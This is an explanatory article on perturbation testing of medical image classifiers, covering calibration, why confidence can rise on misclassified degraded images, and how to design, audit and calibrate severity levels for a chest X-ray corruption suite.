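# Robustness testing of medical image classifiers under input perturbations, and why confidence can rise on misclassified images

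## What a perturbation test asks of a medical image classifier

A medical image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a scan or photograph and either assigns it one diagnosis from a fixed list or marks each of several findings as present or absent. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on test images held back from training, which often come from the same hospitals and machines as the training images. Images in clinical practice vary more, because patients breathe during exposures, technicians choose different settings and archives compress files. A perturbation test imitates this variation. The tester makes a controlled change (a perturbation) to an image that should not alter the correct diagnosis, such as a slight blur, added noise or a shift in brightness. The tester then runs the classifier on both the original, or clean, image and the altered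 one, and compares the outputs.

A classifier outputs a label and a confidence score. A perturbation can change either, and the score is harder to interpret.

### From pixels to a confidence value

Software shrinks a chest X-ray to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves about 50,000 brightness values. Layer by layer, the network turns these into a shorter list of numbers, called features, which respond to edges, textures and larger shapes. CheXNet, the chest X-ray network that *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses as its illustration, has 121 layers. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. This raw score, called the class's logit, can be any number, positive or negative.

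Suppose that the classifier has three classes, normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia, and that exactly one of them applies to each patient. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With made-up logits of 2, 1 and 0 the calculation runs as follows.

| Class | Logit $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Probability |
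|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Viral pneumonia | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here "normal", and that probability, 0.67, is the confidence.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged. The most useful difference is the margin, the gap between the two largest logits, which Kalita and Singh (2026) write as $\gamma$ in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* The margin in the table is 1.0. With two classes, the margin determines the confidence exactly, as $1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$. With more classes, it only limits the range of possible confidences, because the lower-ranked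 classes also receive some of the probability. For example, a margin of 1.0 among three classes allows any confidence from about 0.58 to just under 0.73.

Many chest X-ray systems work differently, since one patient can have both pneumonia and fluid around the lung. Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, trained networks on 14 labels, each a separate yes-or-no question. Each finding has its own logit, and a sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts each logit to a probability independently of the others. A logit of 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.5 and −3 becomes 0.05. A probability of 0.05 for a collapsed lung is also a confidence of 0.95 that the lung has not collapsed, so the classifier can miss a finding with very high confidence even though the probability it reports is small.

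Commercial software may not show every score. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* evaluates hChestXR, a product in routine use at a hospital. The software gives each of eight findings a score from 1 to 100 and counts anything above 50 as positive. The researchers had no access to scores of 50 or below, so they could count the findings the software missed but could not tell how confidently it had missed them.

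### What a confidence value is worth

The softmax formula does not guarantee that a confidence of 0.67 means a 67% chance that the patient's lungs are normal. Doubling the three logits, to 4, 2 and 0, raises confidence from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the order of the classes. Doubling the logits for every image in the test set leaves accuracy unchanged, since no answer changes. Two classifiers can therefore give identical diagnoses for every patient and differ widely in confidence.

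Whether one may treat the numbers as probabilities is something to check against data. The property in question is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: among 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

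$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This applies to groups of predictions. Even in the ideal case, 20 of those 100 are wrong, and all 100 have the same confidence score.

Overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy. A classifier with a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.85 is overconfident by 0.07. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network had a mean confidence well above its accuracy, while the two nearly matched in a much older five-layer design. Modern networks are no longer overconfident as a general rule, although that was a fair description for some years after this study. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found them underconfident on ordinary test images. But when they adapted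 networks to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs in 15 ways, calibration error rose with classification error in every design they tried, including the newer ones, so good calibration on everyday photographs is weak evidence that the same architecture will be well calibrated in a dermatology clinic.

A high confidence score on one image does not show that the answer is right. A softmax classifier always divides a total of 1 among its classes, even when the image belongs to none of them. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses a cell image labelled "plasma cell", a label that can contribute to a diagnosis of multiple myeloma and a course of chemotherapy. A clinician who has only the output cannot tell that the model is overconfident. The score may also depend on the wrong part of the image. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026)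 examines chest drains and types of X-ray machine as shortcuts, which are features that correlate with a disease in the training data but are not signs of it.

Ordinary classifiers make confident errors even on unperturbed images. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026), a study of cross-sectional retinal scans, reports that for some misclassified images the classifier gave the wrong class a probability between about 0.5 and 0.8 and the true class less than about 0.3. The pattern was much the same on training, validation and test images, so late overfitting probably doesn't fully explain it.

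*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more drastic test, in which models that handle both images and text had to choose a category for a mammogram. The experimenters then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated or blank picture, or left it out, so that "none of the above" became the right response. MedGemma, one of the models, kept choosing a category, with a mean confidence of about 95 out of 100. Replacing or removing the image is not a perturbation in the sense used here, because it changes the correct answer, and such models differ from a plain softmax classifier. Still, the result shows that a model's confidence can be high even without a mammogram to support its answer.

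### Plausible changes, deliberate changes and another hospital

People use "robustness" to mean at least three things, and a model can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Average-case robustness concerns plausible image changes that are not tailored to the model. The tester applies a chosen set of changes to many images and reports how often the classifier is still right. Islam and colleagues did this for chest X-rays and skin lesions by altering brightness, contrast, sharpness and gamma (a curve that lightens or darkens the mid-tones) and by adding blur. Zhang and colleagues define a closely related quantity for a single image, the probability that the classifier gives the correct label when a change is drawn at random from a stated distribution. In their tests on tissue slides from the colon and rectum, one standard network was 90.68% accurate on clean images but scored 40.20%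 on this measure under motion blur. Any such figure depends on which changes the tester includes and how much weight each one gets.

Worst-case robustness concerns the most damaging change within some limit. An adversary, or an algorithm in the role of one, searches for a small alteration $\delta$ that makes this particular classifier fail on this particular image. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two ideas side by side. For a classifier $f$, images $x$ with true labels $y$, and a set $C$ of common corruptions $c$, they contrast

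$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big] \qquad \text{with} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y).$$

The left-hand expression is an average over corruptions, and the right-hand one is a minimum over all alterations smaller than a budget $b$. The two can differ enormously. If one alteration in a million makes a classifier fail, the average barely changes, but that single alteration determines the minimum. Confidence can also be tested in the worst case. *CalCErt* (2026) derives approximate upper limits on how far a medical classifier's confidence, and with it the calibration error, can move under any change of bounded size. This is difficult because the label may change along with the confidence.

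Moving a classifier to a new hospital differs from perturbing its inputs because the patients change as well as the images. *MVC-Bench* (2026) lists some sources of variation, including cameras and clinics for retinal photographs, staining for tissue slides, and disease prevalence and demographics for chest X-rays. Such a move may worsen calibration even if accuracy is unchanged. The benchmark also ranks methods for correcting calibration in the original setting and in new ones. For most of the networks it tested on retinal disease, the two rankings were almost unrelated or ran in opposite directions. Conditions at a single site can also change. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) lists patient demographics, imaging hardware, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards as factors that shift over time and can reduce a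 model's performance.

Islam and colleagues also tested their chest X-ray networks, trained on the CheXpert collection, on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random image with a given label above a random image without it. For one network, on images of White patients, the AUC for "no finding" dropped from 0.87 to 0.82, while for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) it rose from 0.86 to 0.88. A comparison like this cannot show which of the many differences between the hospitals was responsible. A perturbation test can better isolate a cause, since it compares each image with a copy that has one known change, while the patient and disease stay the same. But it is less realistic, and a classifier that withstands every blur and brightness shift in the test may still fail on a scanner that alters images in some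 other way.

The perturbation tests discussed here mainly measure average-case behaviour. They are modelled on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet photographs. It is scored by counting wrong answers, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

### The puzzle

Degrading an image can make a classifier more confident in some of its wrong answers, even though a degraded image contains less information than a clean one. A radiologist reading a blurred film would normally hedge more, and it seems natural to expect a classifier's confidence to fall too, especially on an image it had already misclassified.

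Softmax can easily produce this effect. If the patient whose X-ray appears in the table actually has bacterial pneumonia, "normal" at 0.67 is an error. A blur that removes the fine texture supporting "bacterial pneumonia" could lower that logit from 1.0 to 0.0 and leave the other two unchanged. Confidence in "normal" would then rise to 0.79 and the margin would double, although the image contains no new sign of a healthy chest. This example is invented, and how often real networks behave this way has to be measured. An image that keeps the same wrong class before and after the perturbation is a persistent error. Kalita and Singh found many such errors in models for retinal scans.

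Confidence can also rise when a correct prediction becomes wrong. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) gives a two-class example in which an image can go from a probability of 0.6 for its true class to 0.8 for the other class. This change of predicted class is called a flip. Anyone who logs only the top probability will record a gain of 0.2 and miss that the two numbers belong to different diagnoses.

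Growing overconfidence is different from rising confidence, and less surprising. Suppose a perturbation cuts accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60 and mean confidence from 0.92 to 0.80. Overconfidence, the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy, grows from 0.02 to 0.20 even though confidence falls. Hekler and colleagues report that shifts in the data generally raise confidence relative to accuracy, but this does not by itself mean that confidence rose on any image.

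An actual rise in confidence on a misclassified image matters most where confident results skip human review. ChestLink, for example, removes "high-confidence normal" chest X-rays from the radiologist's worklist, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) examines a similar arrangement, in which only low-confidence cases go to a person. If blur raises the confidence of a wrong "normal" above the threshold in such a system, the image skips the person who might have caught the error.

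## Designing the perturbation suite

A perturbation suite is a fixed set of image changes, each at stated strengths, that a tester applies to the same test images for every model under comparison. Most medical suites copy the format of ImageNet-C, but they need different perturbations because its makers chose theirs for everyday photographs. For example, ImageNet-C includes fog, which does not occur in mammograms, but not the air bubbles under glass that appear in some medical images. Islam and colleagues therefore treat the choice of stress tests as specific to the data and the task. Designing a suite starts with identifying the faults that occur in one type of image, before choosing the software to simulate them.

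### How the images go wrong

A good way to get a complete list of corruptions is to follow an image from the patient to the archive and ask what can fail at each step. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for pathology in *Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation*. They identified 21 corruptions and called their method of reproducing them OmniCE. A damaged blade tears the tissue or leaves fine lines across it, and a blade that vibrates in its holder cuts parallel slits. A loosely attached blade slices thick and thin bands, which take up stain differently. Bubbles and folds appear when the slide is not flat. The two standard dyes, haematoxylin (which colours cell nuclei blue-purple) and eosin (which colours most of the rest pink), can each be too strong or too weak, and leftover wax, xylene or alkali makes the staining patchy. The scanner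 then adds faults such as a warm or cold colour cast from the lamp, wrong exposure and poor focus.

In a chest X-ray, photons arrive at the detector at random, so a low dose leaves a grainy texture known as quantum mottle. Heat and electrical variation in the detector add electronic noise. In *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025) simulate the two separately, because mottle depends on how many photons reach each pixel and electronic noise does not. The patient may also breathe or lean during the exposure. Afterwards the manufacturer's software adjusts the tones, and an archive may compress the file.

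Reusing a stored image can also cause faults. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, give the example of a classifier trained on slides at 40-fold magnification that later receives slides at 20-fold. Enlarging these to twice their size makes them blocky, because it cannot restore detail the scanner never recorded.

### Turning faults into image operations

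*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is the most convenient catalogue of operations. It builds on a public collection of 12 medical datasets, with images of 224 by 224 pixels, and chooses the corruptions for each dataset from the literature on that type of image. Every dataset gets JPEG compression and pixelation. The table lists the other corruptions for the main image types. Plus and minus signs mark increases and decreases, which count as separate corruptions. The last column includes JPEG and pixelation.

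| Image type | Noise | Blur | Light and colour | Specific to the type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, blood cells | none | defocus, motion | brightness +/−, contrast +/−, saturation | stain deposits, air bubbles | 11 |
| Chest X-ray, abdominal CT | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | brightness +/−, contrast +/− | gamma +/− | 13 |
| Skin (dermatoscope) | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | defocus, motion, zoom | brightness +/−, contrast +/− | black corners, overlaid characters | 15 |
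| Retinal photographs | Gaussian, speckle | defocus, motion | brightness −, contrast − | none | 8 |
| Retinal OCT | speckle | defocus, motion | contrast − | none | 6 |
| Breast ultrasound | speckle | motion | brightness +/−, contrast − | none | 7 |

Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons, impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white, and speckle noise is stronger in brighter pixels. Speckle lowers contrast in optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sectional scans of the retina, so the OCT list includes reduced contrast but not increased contrast. For retinal photographs, the paper's table lists motion blur but its text lists Gaussian blur, so anyone reusing the suite should take the list from the published code.

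*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same 14 perturbations, including snow and spatter, to skin, retinal and chest X-ray images. If a melanoma classifier changes its answer under simulated snow, its decision was probably fragile, so the test has some value. But snow doesn't occur in real dermatoscope images, so nobody can convert the result into an expected error rate. The simulated flakes may also cover a small lesion completely.

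The 2021 list includes geometric changes, such as rotation, shift, tilt and scale, which MedMNIST-C lacks. Patients stand at slightly different angles and distances, so a suite for X-rays ought to include at least small rotations. Horizontal flips are riskier. Islam and colleagues note that earlier stress tests used them. Flipping an image of a skin lesion is probably harmless, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the right, which is itself an abnormal finding.

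Some variation comes from the choice of display settings rather than from a fault. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units, and the viewer picks a window, which is the range of densities spread over the available greys. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses two such windows as perturbations when testing organ classification. The lung window has a width of 1500 and is centred on −600, so its greys run from −1350 to 150. The bone window has a width of 4000, so a 50-unit difference in density between two organs covers just over 1% of the grey scale. This window is a realistic setting, but it removes most of the evidence needed to tell soft organs apart, and a radiologist would not choose it for that task.

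### Setting severity levels

Test suites usually apply each operation at five severity levels, following ImageNet-C. The levels have no fixed magnitude, and MedMNIST-C sets them separately for each dataset. Di Salvo and colleagues give the example of increased brightness, where the multiplying factor might run from 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5. Other studies have used quite different ranges. *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) tested chest X-ray models at four levels, with much larger steps.

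| Source | Images | Brightness factors | Gaussian noise (standard deviation, pixels from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalita and Singh | photographs, OCT | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| Mansur and colleagues | chest X-ray | 0.3, 0.6, 1.6, 2.2 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 |
| Jiu and colleagues | chest X-ray | not varied | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |

The mildest noise in the last row is ten times as strong as the only noise in the first row, so saying that a model "withstands level 1 noise" is meaningless without the noise parameter. A report should include the parameters next to every result.

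If an operation can go both ways, such as brightness scaling, the suite should include both directions, because they damage the image differently. Multiplying pixel values between 0 and 1 by 1.9 turns everything above 0.53 pure white, so bone, heart and a patch of dense pneumonia may merge into one featureless area. Multiplying by 0.3 clips nothing, but if the software then saves the image with the usual 256 grey levels, only 77 of them remain in use. In the 2026 tests on bowel tissue by Zhang and colleagues, one network was right 62.84% of the time on brightened slides and 76.83% on darkened ones, a difference that averaging the two results would have hidden.

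OmniCE sets level 5, its highest severity, at the worst case that its designers and senior pathologists agreed could plausibly occur in a clinic, and divides the range below it into equal intervals. This bases level 5 on clinical experience, but equal intervals in a software parameter are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty.

Jiu and colleagues tie the levels to a physical quantity instead. For quantum mottle they start at 1,000 photons per pixel, which they take as a realistic low dose, and reduce the count with the severity $s$:

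$$N(s) = \frac{1000}{s^2}, \qquad \text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\sqrt{1000\,I}}{s}$$

Here $I$ is the pixel's brightness, between 0 and 1. The noise in a photon count grows with the square root of the count, so dividing the count by $s^2$ divides the signal-to-noise ratio by exactly $s$. For a mid-grey pixel ($I = 0.5$), the ratio falls from about 22 at $s = 1$ to about 2.2 at $s = 10$, where 10 photons per pixel remain. The paper describes that last setting as an extreme stress test, not a model of routine exposure. It helps to mark such levels in a suite so that nobody averages them with the plausible ones. The photon counts are also approximate, because Jiu and colleagues say they calibrated the noise with heuristic constants rather than physical measurements, and the pixel values of a finished radiograph only roughly indicate how many photons reached the detector.

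A suite meant to study confidence should keep every severity level, because confidence may fall at mild levels and climb again at severe ones. For accuracy, a single moderate level is reasonable. Islam and colleagues ran 30 perturbations but plotted only one moderate step in each direction, because they had found that performance changed steadily with severity.

### Checking that the diagnosis survives

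By definition, a perturbation leaves the correct diagnosis unchanged, but testers can't assume that a blur or darkening does so until someone has looked at the images. The risk is greatest for small signs. A collapsed lung, for example, may appear only as a very thin line near the ribs. If a blur erases the line, the patient still has a collapsed lung, but anyone reading the image would naturally conclude that there is no collapse. If the tester keeps the original label, a classifier that confidently predicts "no collapse" will be marked wrong for an error that any radiologist would also have made.

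Zhang, Sun and colleagues carried out one of the few published checks of whether perturbed images are realistic and recognisable. They built a suite of nine corruptions at five levels for two pathology datasets. PatchCamelyon contains small patches of lymph-node tissue, some with metastatic cancer, and LocalTCT contains cervical cells in six categories. They applied every corruption at every level to three images from each dataset, producing 135 perturbed images per dataset. Experts then judged whether each image was likely to occur in reality and whether they could still recognise it correctly.

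| Dataset | Images reviewed | Judged realistic | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon | 135 | 127 (94%) | 118 (87%) |
| LocalTCT | 135 | 130 (96%) | 127 (94%) |

These results broadly justify the suite. But the experts failed to recognise 17 of the PatchCamelyon images and rejected only 8 as unrealistic, so at least 9 images looked realistic even though the experts could not recognise them. A suite therefore has to be checked for both realism and preservation of the diagnosis. The totals also do not show which operations, levels or original images produced the 17 failures. If the failures cluster at levels 4 and 5 of one operation, that operation needs a lower maximum level. If they all come from one of the three original images, that image may have been hard to read even before perturbation.

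A stronger check would mix clean images in with the perturbed ones without telling the reader which is which. Kalita and Singh showed a vision-language model 360 perturbed pictures and 60 clean controls, without the original labels, and it assigned the original class to all 420. The pictures came only from their three photograph datasets, so the check did not cover the OCT scans, the study's one medical dataset. They also did not ask human raters.

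The number of images also matters. If a reader recognises all of 20 images for one operation at one level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). With 60 images and no failures, the limit drops to about 5%. At 60 images each, a suite of 60 operation-and-level combinations would need 3,600 readings, and few radiologists will volunteer to do that many. A sensible way to reduce the number is to check the highest level of each operation first and check lower levels only where the highest fails.

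### One perturbation at a time, or several

Real images often have several faults at once. For this reason, Dai and Berleant (2021) argue for testing perturbations in pairs in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*. They built 69 sets of small photographs for these tests. One set is clean, and the others have salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise, Gaussian noise or rotation, alone or in pairs, with each pair applied in both orders.

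Testing combinations of perturbations is difficult because the number of tests grows quickly. In *TestifAI*, a framework for testing combined perturbations, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) work through a case with three operations, each absent or present at one of five levels. This gives 15 tests with a single operation, 75 with two and 125 with all three, for a total of 216 including the clean images. If every order of application counts as a separate test, the total is 916. The full set for the 13 chest X-ray corruptions of MedMNIST-C would be too large to run.

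Testers can avoid running every combination of perturbations by predicting the combined results from the single ones. Arif and colleagues reason that if two perturbations act independently, and a model is right on 90% of images under one and 80% under the other, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% under both. The tester can run the pairs, compare the results with these predictions in a chi-squared test, and skip the triples where the predictions hold. For perturbations that interact, their framework trains a small auxiliary model on the single and paired results. In trials on five image and language tasks, the framework predicted the results for three and four perturbations with an overall error below 7%.

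The multiplication rule can underestimate the accuracy of medical classifiers under combined perturbations, because these classifiers are often wrong on clean images. Suppose a classifier is right on 63% of clean scans and neither of two perturbations has any effect. The rule gives 0.63 × 0.63 = 40% for the pair, but the true figure is 63%, because the rule counts the errors on clean scans twice. Dividing the product by the clean accuracy corrects this example, but still assumes that no perturbation turns a wrong answer into a right one.

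For a study of confidence, single perturbations should form the core of the suite, because only they link a change in the output to one cause. The suite can then include a few combinations of faults that occur together, such as blur and noise, which may both appear in a portable bedside X-ray. Combined perturbations should be applied in the order the faults occur. Movement blurs the pattern of photons before the detector adds its noise, and compression comes last. Blurring after adding the noise would smooth away much of the noise and produce an image that no machine makes. Keeping to the physical order brings the number of tests back down from 916 to 216, before any other reductions.

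### Auditing what the operations do

A suite that looks sensible can still contain operations that have no effect, or a much larger one than intended. Kalita and Singh measured the effects of six mild operations on three sets of photographs (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Intel-Scene) and on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans stored at only 28 by 28 pixels. The first number in each cell below is the average distance between the clean and perturbed images at the network's input, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. The second is the share of predictions that flipped, averaged over four networks and three random seeds.

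| Dataset | Rotation by 2° | Brightness × 1.1 | Noise, 0.01 | Contrast × 1.1 | Slight blur | JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.2 / 9.8% | 19.1 / 2.8% | 2.6 / 6.1% | 7.6 / 2.5% | 5.5 / 9.1% | 9.3 / 21.7% |
| STL-10 | 39.0 / 3.6% | 18.0 / 0.9% | 2.6 / 1.8% | 7.7 / 0.7% | 5.3 / 2.2% | 8.5 / 5.1% |
| Intel-Scene | 50.9 / 5.2% | 18.1 / 1.2% | 2.6 / 2.0% | 8.0 / 1.1% | 7.6 / 2.5% | 7.5 / 3.2% |
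| OCTMNIST | 0.0 / 0.0% | 8.3 / 3.7% | 2.6 / 21.9% | 5.4 / 3.6% | 6.1 / 14.9% | 0.6 / 2.3% |

The zeros for rotation on OCTMNIST are exact because rotating by 2° left every image unchanged. The software gave each pixel of the rotated image the value of the nearest pixel in the original. In a 28×28 image, no pixel is more than 13.5 rows or columns from the centre, so a 2° rotation shifts each pixel by at most 0.48 of a pixel along either axis, which rounds to zero. The CIFAR-10 images, at 32×32, are just large enough for the outermost pixels to move.

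If nobody notices a null operation like this, the model looks more stable than it is, because one of the six tests was never really carried out. The flip rate on OCTMNIST averages 7.7% over all six operations, but 9.3% without the rotation.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 flipped about 2% of predictions on STL-10 and Intel-Scene, but 21.9% on the retinal scans. It was about ten times as disruptive on the medical images, even at the same pixel distance. Parameters tuned on photographs are thus a poor guide to how hard a test will be on scans.

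A tester who sets severity levels by matching pixel distances will get operations of very unequal difficulty. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved the images half as far as the brightness change did but flipped nearly eight times as many predictions. On Intel-Scene, rotation moved the images 20 times as far as noise did but flipped only two and a half times as many predictions. A uniform change in brightness produces a large distance because it touches every pixel, but it mostly preserves the edges and textures that the network responds to.

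Flip rates show difficulty more directly, but they depend on the model. If the tester adjusts the perturbation levels until the predictions of the model under test flip 10% of the time, the suite no longer tests that model's robustness. The audit should use models other than the one under test, or at least different images.

#### Operations before resizing

Kalita and Singh applied their operations at the stored size of each image, before enlarging it for the network. In clinical practice, images are usually shrunk instead, which makes the order of perturbing and resizing matter even more. Suppose an X-ray is 2,688 pixels wide and the network takes images 224 pixels wide, a 12-fold reduction. If the software shrinks the image by averaging, each block of 144 pixels becomes one, which divides independent noise by the square root of 144, or 12. Noise of 0.12 in the original then reaches the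 network as 0.01. If the tester adds the noise after shrinking the image, the network receives the full 0.12, which is 12 times too much.

The effects of blur and compression also depend on whether they are applied before or after resizing. A blur three pixels wide in the original is a quarter of a pixel wide after shrinking, so it has almost no effect. JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If compression comes before shrinking, each block ends up smaller than one pixel of the final image, but if it comes after, each block covers a visible square. The test suite should apply both perturbations before resizing, because the faults they simulate occur in the detector and the archive, and the image is resized only just before it enters the network.

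The OCT rotation doesn't contradict this. A 2° turn after enlargement to 224 pixels would have moved the outer pixels by nearly 4 pixels, but the rotation failed because the scans had already been reduced to 28 pixels. Testers should start from the original files whenever possible. MedMNIST-C starts from 224-pixel images, so its levels describe damage at about the scale of the network's input, not the scanner's.

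#### Fixed random seeds

Noise changes each time the software generates it, so if two models are tested on different draws, part of the difference between their results is due to chance. Near the decision boundary, a new draw alone can flip a prediction. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, gives every model the same noise. It is safer to save the perturbed files or to derive a separate seed from each image's identifier, which keeps the noise the same even if the images arrive in a different order.

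A single seed can't show how much results vary with the random draw of noise. Kalita and Singh sensibly repeated every run with seeds 42, 43 and 44. But their seed also controls which images they evaluate and, for the networks they trained themselves, the training of the final layer, so the spread between runs reflects all of these sources. To measure the effect of the noise alone, a tester should hold the model and the images fixed and change only the noise seed.

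### An example suite for chest X-rays

The suite below applies these rules to chest X-rays. It assumes original files about 2,700 pixels wide, pixel values from 0 to 1, and a network input of 224 pixels. The brightness increases follow the MedMNIST-C example in even steps, and the photon counts cover the milder part of the range used by Jiu and colleagues. The other values are starting points and may well change after the checks in the last column.

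| Operation | Cause | Parameters, levels 1 to 5 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up | exposure, display settings | × 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 | share of pixels turned pure white; dense lung still distinct from bone |
| Brightness down | exposure, display settings | × 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | number of grey levels left after saving |
| Contrast, up and down | differences between machines | × 1.1 to 1.5 and × 0.9 to 0.5, around the image mean | faint shadows still visible |
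| Gamma, up and down | manufacturer's tone curve | exponent 1.1, 1.25, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0 and 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | lung markings visible behind the heart |
| Quantum mottle | low dose | 1,000, 500, 250, 125, 62.5 photons per pixel | small nodules still recognisable |
| Electronic noise | hot or faulty detector | standard deviation 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 | image still changed after shrinking |
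| Motion blur | breathing, movement | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 mm | edge of a collapsed lung still visible |
| JPEG compression | archive, file transfer | quality 90, 75, 60, 45, 30 | no block edges that resemble a finding |
| Rotation, left and right | patient leaning | 1°, 2°, 3°, 4°, 5° | no anatomy cut off; filled corners look natural |
| Motion blur, then mottle, then JPEG | bedside X-ray | all at level 2, all at level 4 | whole image plausible to a radiographer |

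Counting each direction as a separate operation, the suite has 12 single operations at five levels each, plus two combinations, which gives 62 perturbed copies of every test image. For 10,000 X-rays, the model has to run 620,000 times, plus once on each clean image. That is a manageable amount of computation for an ordinary classifier.

The table gives the blur in millimetres because a patient's movement has a physical size, while its width in pixels depends on the detector. For mottle at 62.5 photons per pixel, the noise on a mid-grey area is about 0.09 in the original file, but only about 0.007 after the image is reduced 12-fold for the network. The milder mottle levels may therefore have almost no effect. If so, the tester should report that low-dose grain mostly averages out at this input size, and should not keep increasing the noise until an effect appears.

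The suite also deliberately omits chest drains, pacemakers and jewellery. These objects vary between patients and can mislead a classifier, but adding them to an image changes what it shows, so it is hard to be sure that the correct label stays the same.

### Simple filters, physical models and repeat captures

Every operation in the example is a filter or formula that takes a few lines of code, but OmniCE uses more elaborate methods. To change the staining of a slide, it separates the image into the contributions of the two dyes and then scales each one. To make a crack, its designers used engineering software to simulate pulling on a tissue section with a set stiffness, then transferred the resulting deformation to the slide. For defocus, they used the wavelengths of red, green and blue light and the properties of a microscope lens to calculate how the lens spreads each color. For comparable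 changes, the 2022 pathology suite uses a ready-made blur kernel and general adjustments of hue, saturation and brightness.

The physical approach is useful when a simple filter cannot reproduce the fault. Weak haematoxylin makes the nuclei pale but leaves the pink background unchanged, and pathologists base much of the diagnosis on the nuclei. A general hue or saturation filter alters both dyes together, so no setting can reproduce this effect. For a change in overall exposure, the two approaches are nearly equivalent, since OmniCE also just scales the pixel values.

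Physical modelling brings its own assumptions. In the CT study that used display windows as perturbations, the researchers also simulated a 5 mm movement, a low dose and the streaks that appear behind very dense tissue. They did this in the scanner's projection data, before reconstruction, where such faults arise. This produced streaks and shading that a filter on the finished image would miss, but the researchers approximated the fan-shaped beam of a clinical scanner with parallel rays. OmniCE had to even out the staining of its PatchCamelyon images before grading stain faults, because "30% too strong" has no fixed meaning when hospitals differ in what is normal. Each such step makes the suite harder to reproduce, and an error in the simulation is harder to spot than a wrong brightness factor.

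Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested how well artificial faults represent real variation by comparing models' errors on their corrupted images with the same models' errors on the real test sets. The cervical cell test images came from more than six hospitals that had supplied no training data. Error on the clean validation images did not predict error on this test set (correlation −0.02), but error on the corrupted images did to some extent (0.45). On PatchCamelyon, the correlation was 0.37 for clean images and 0.51 for corrupted ones. Even simple filters therefore captured something that clean images missed. However, a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in test error between models, and each correlation was calculated from 30 points.

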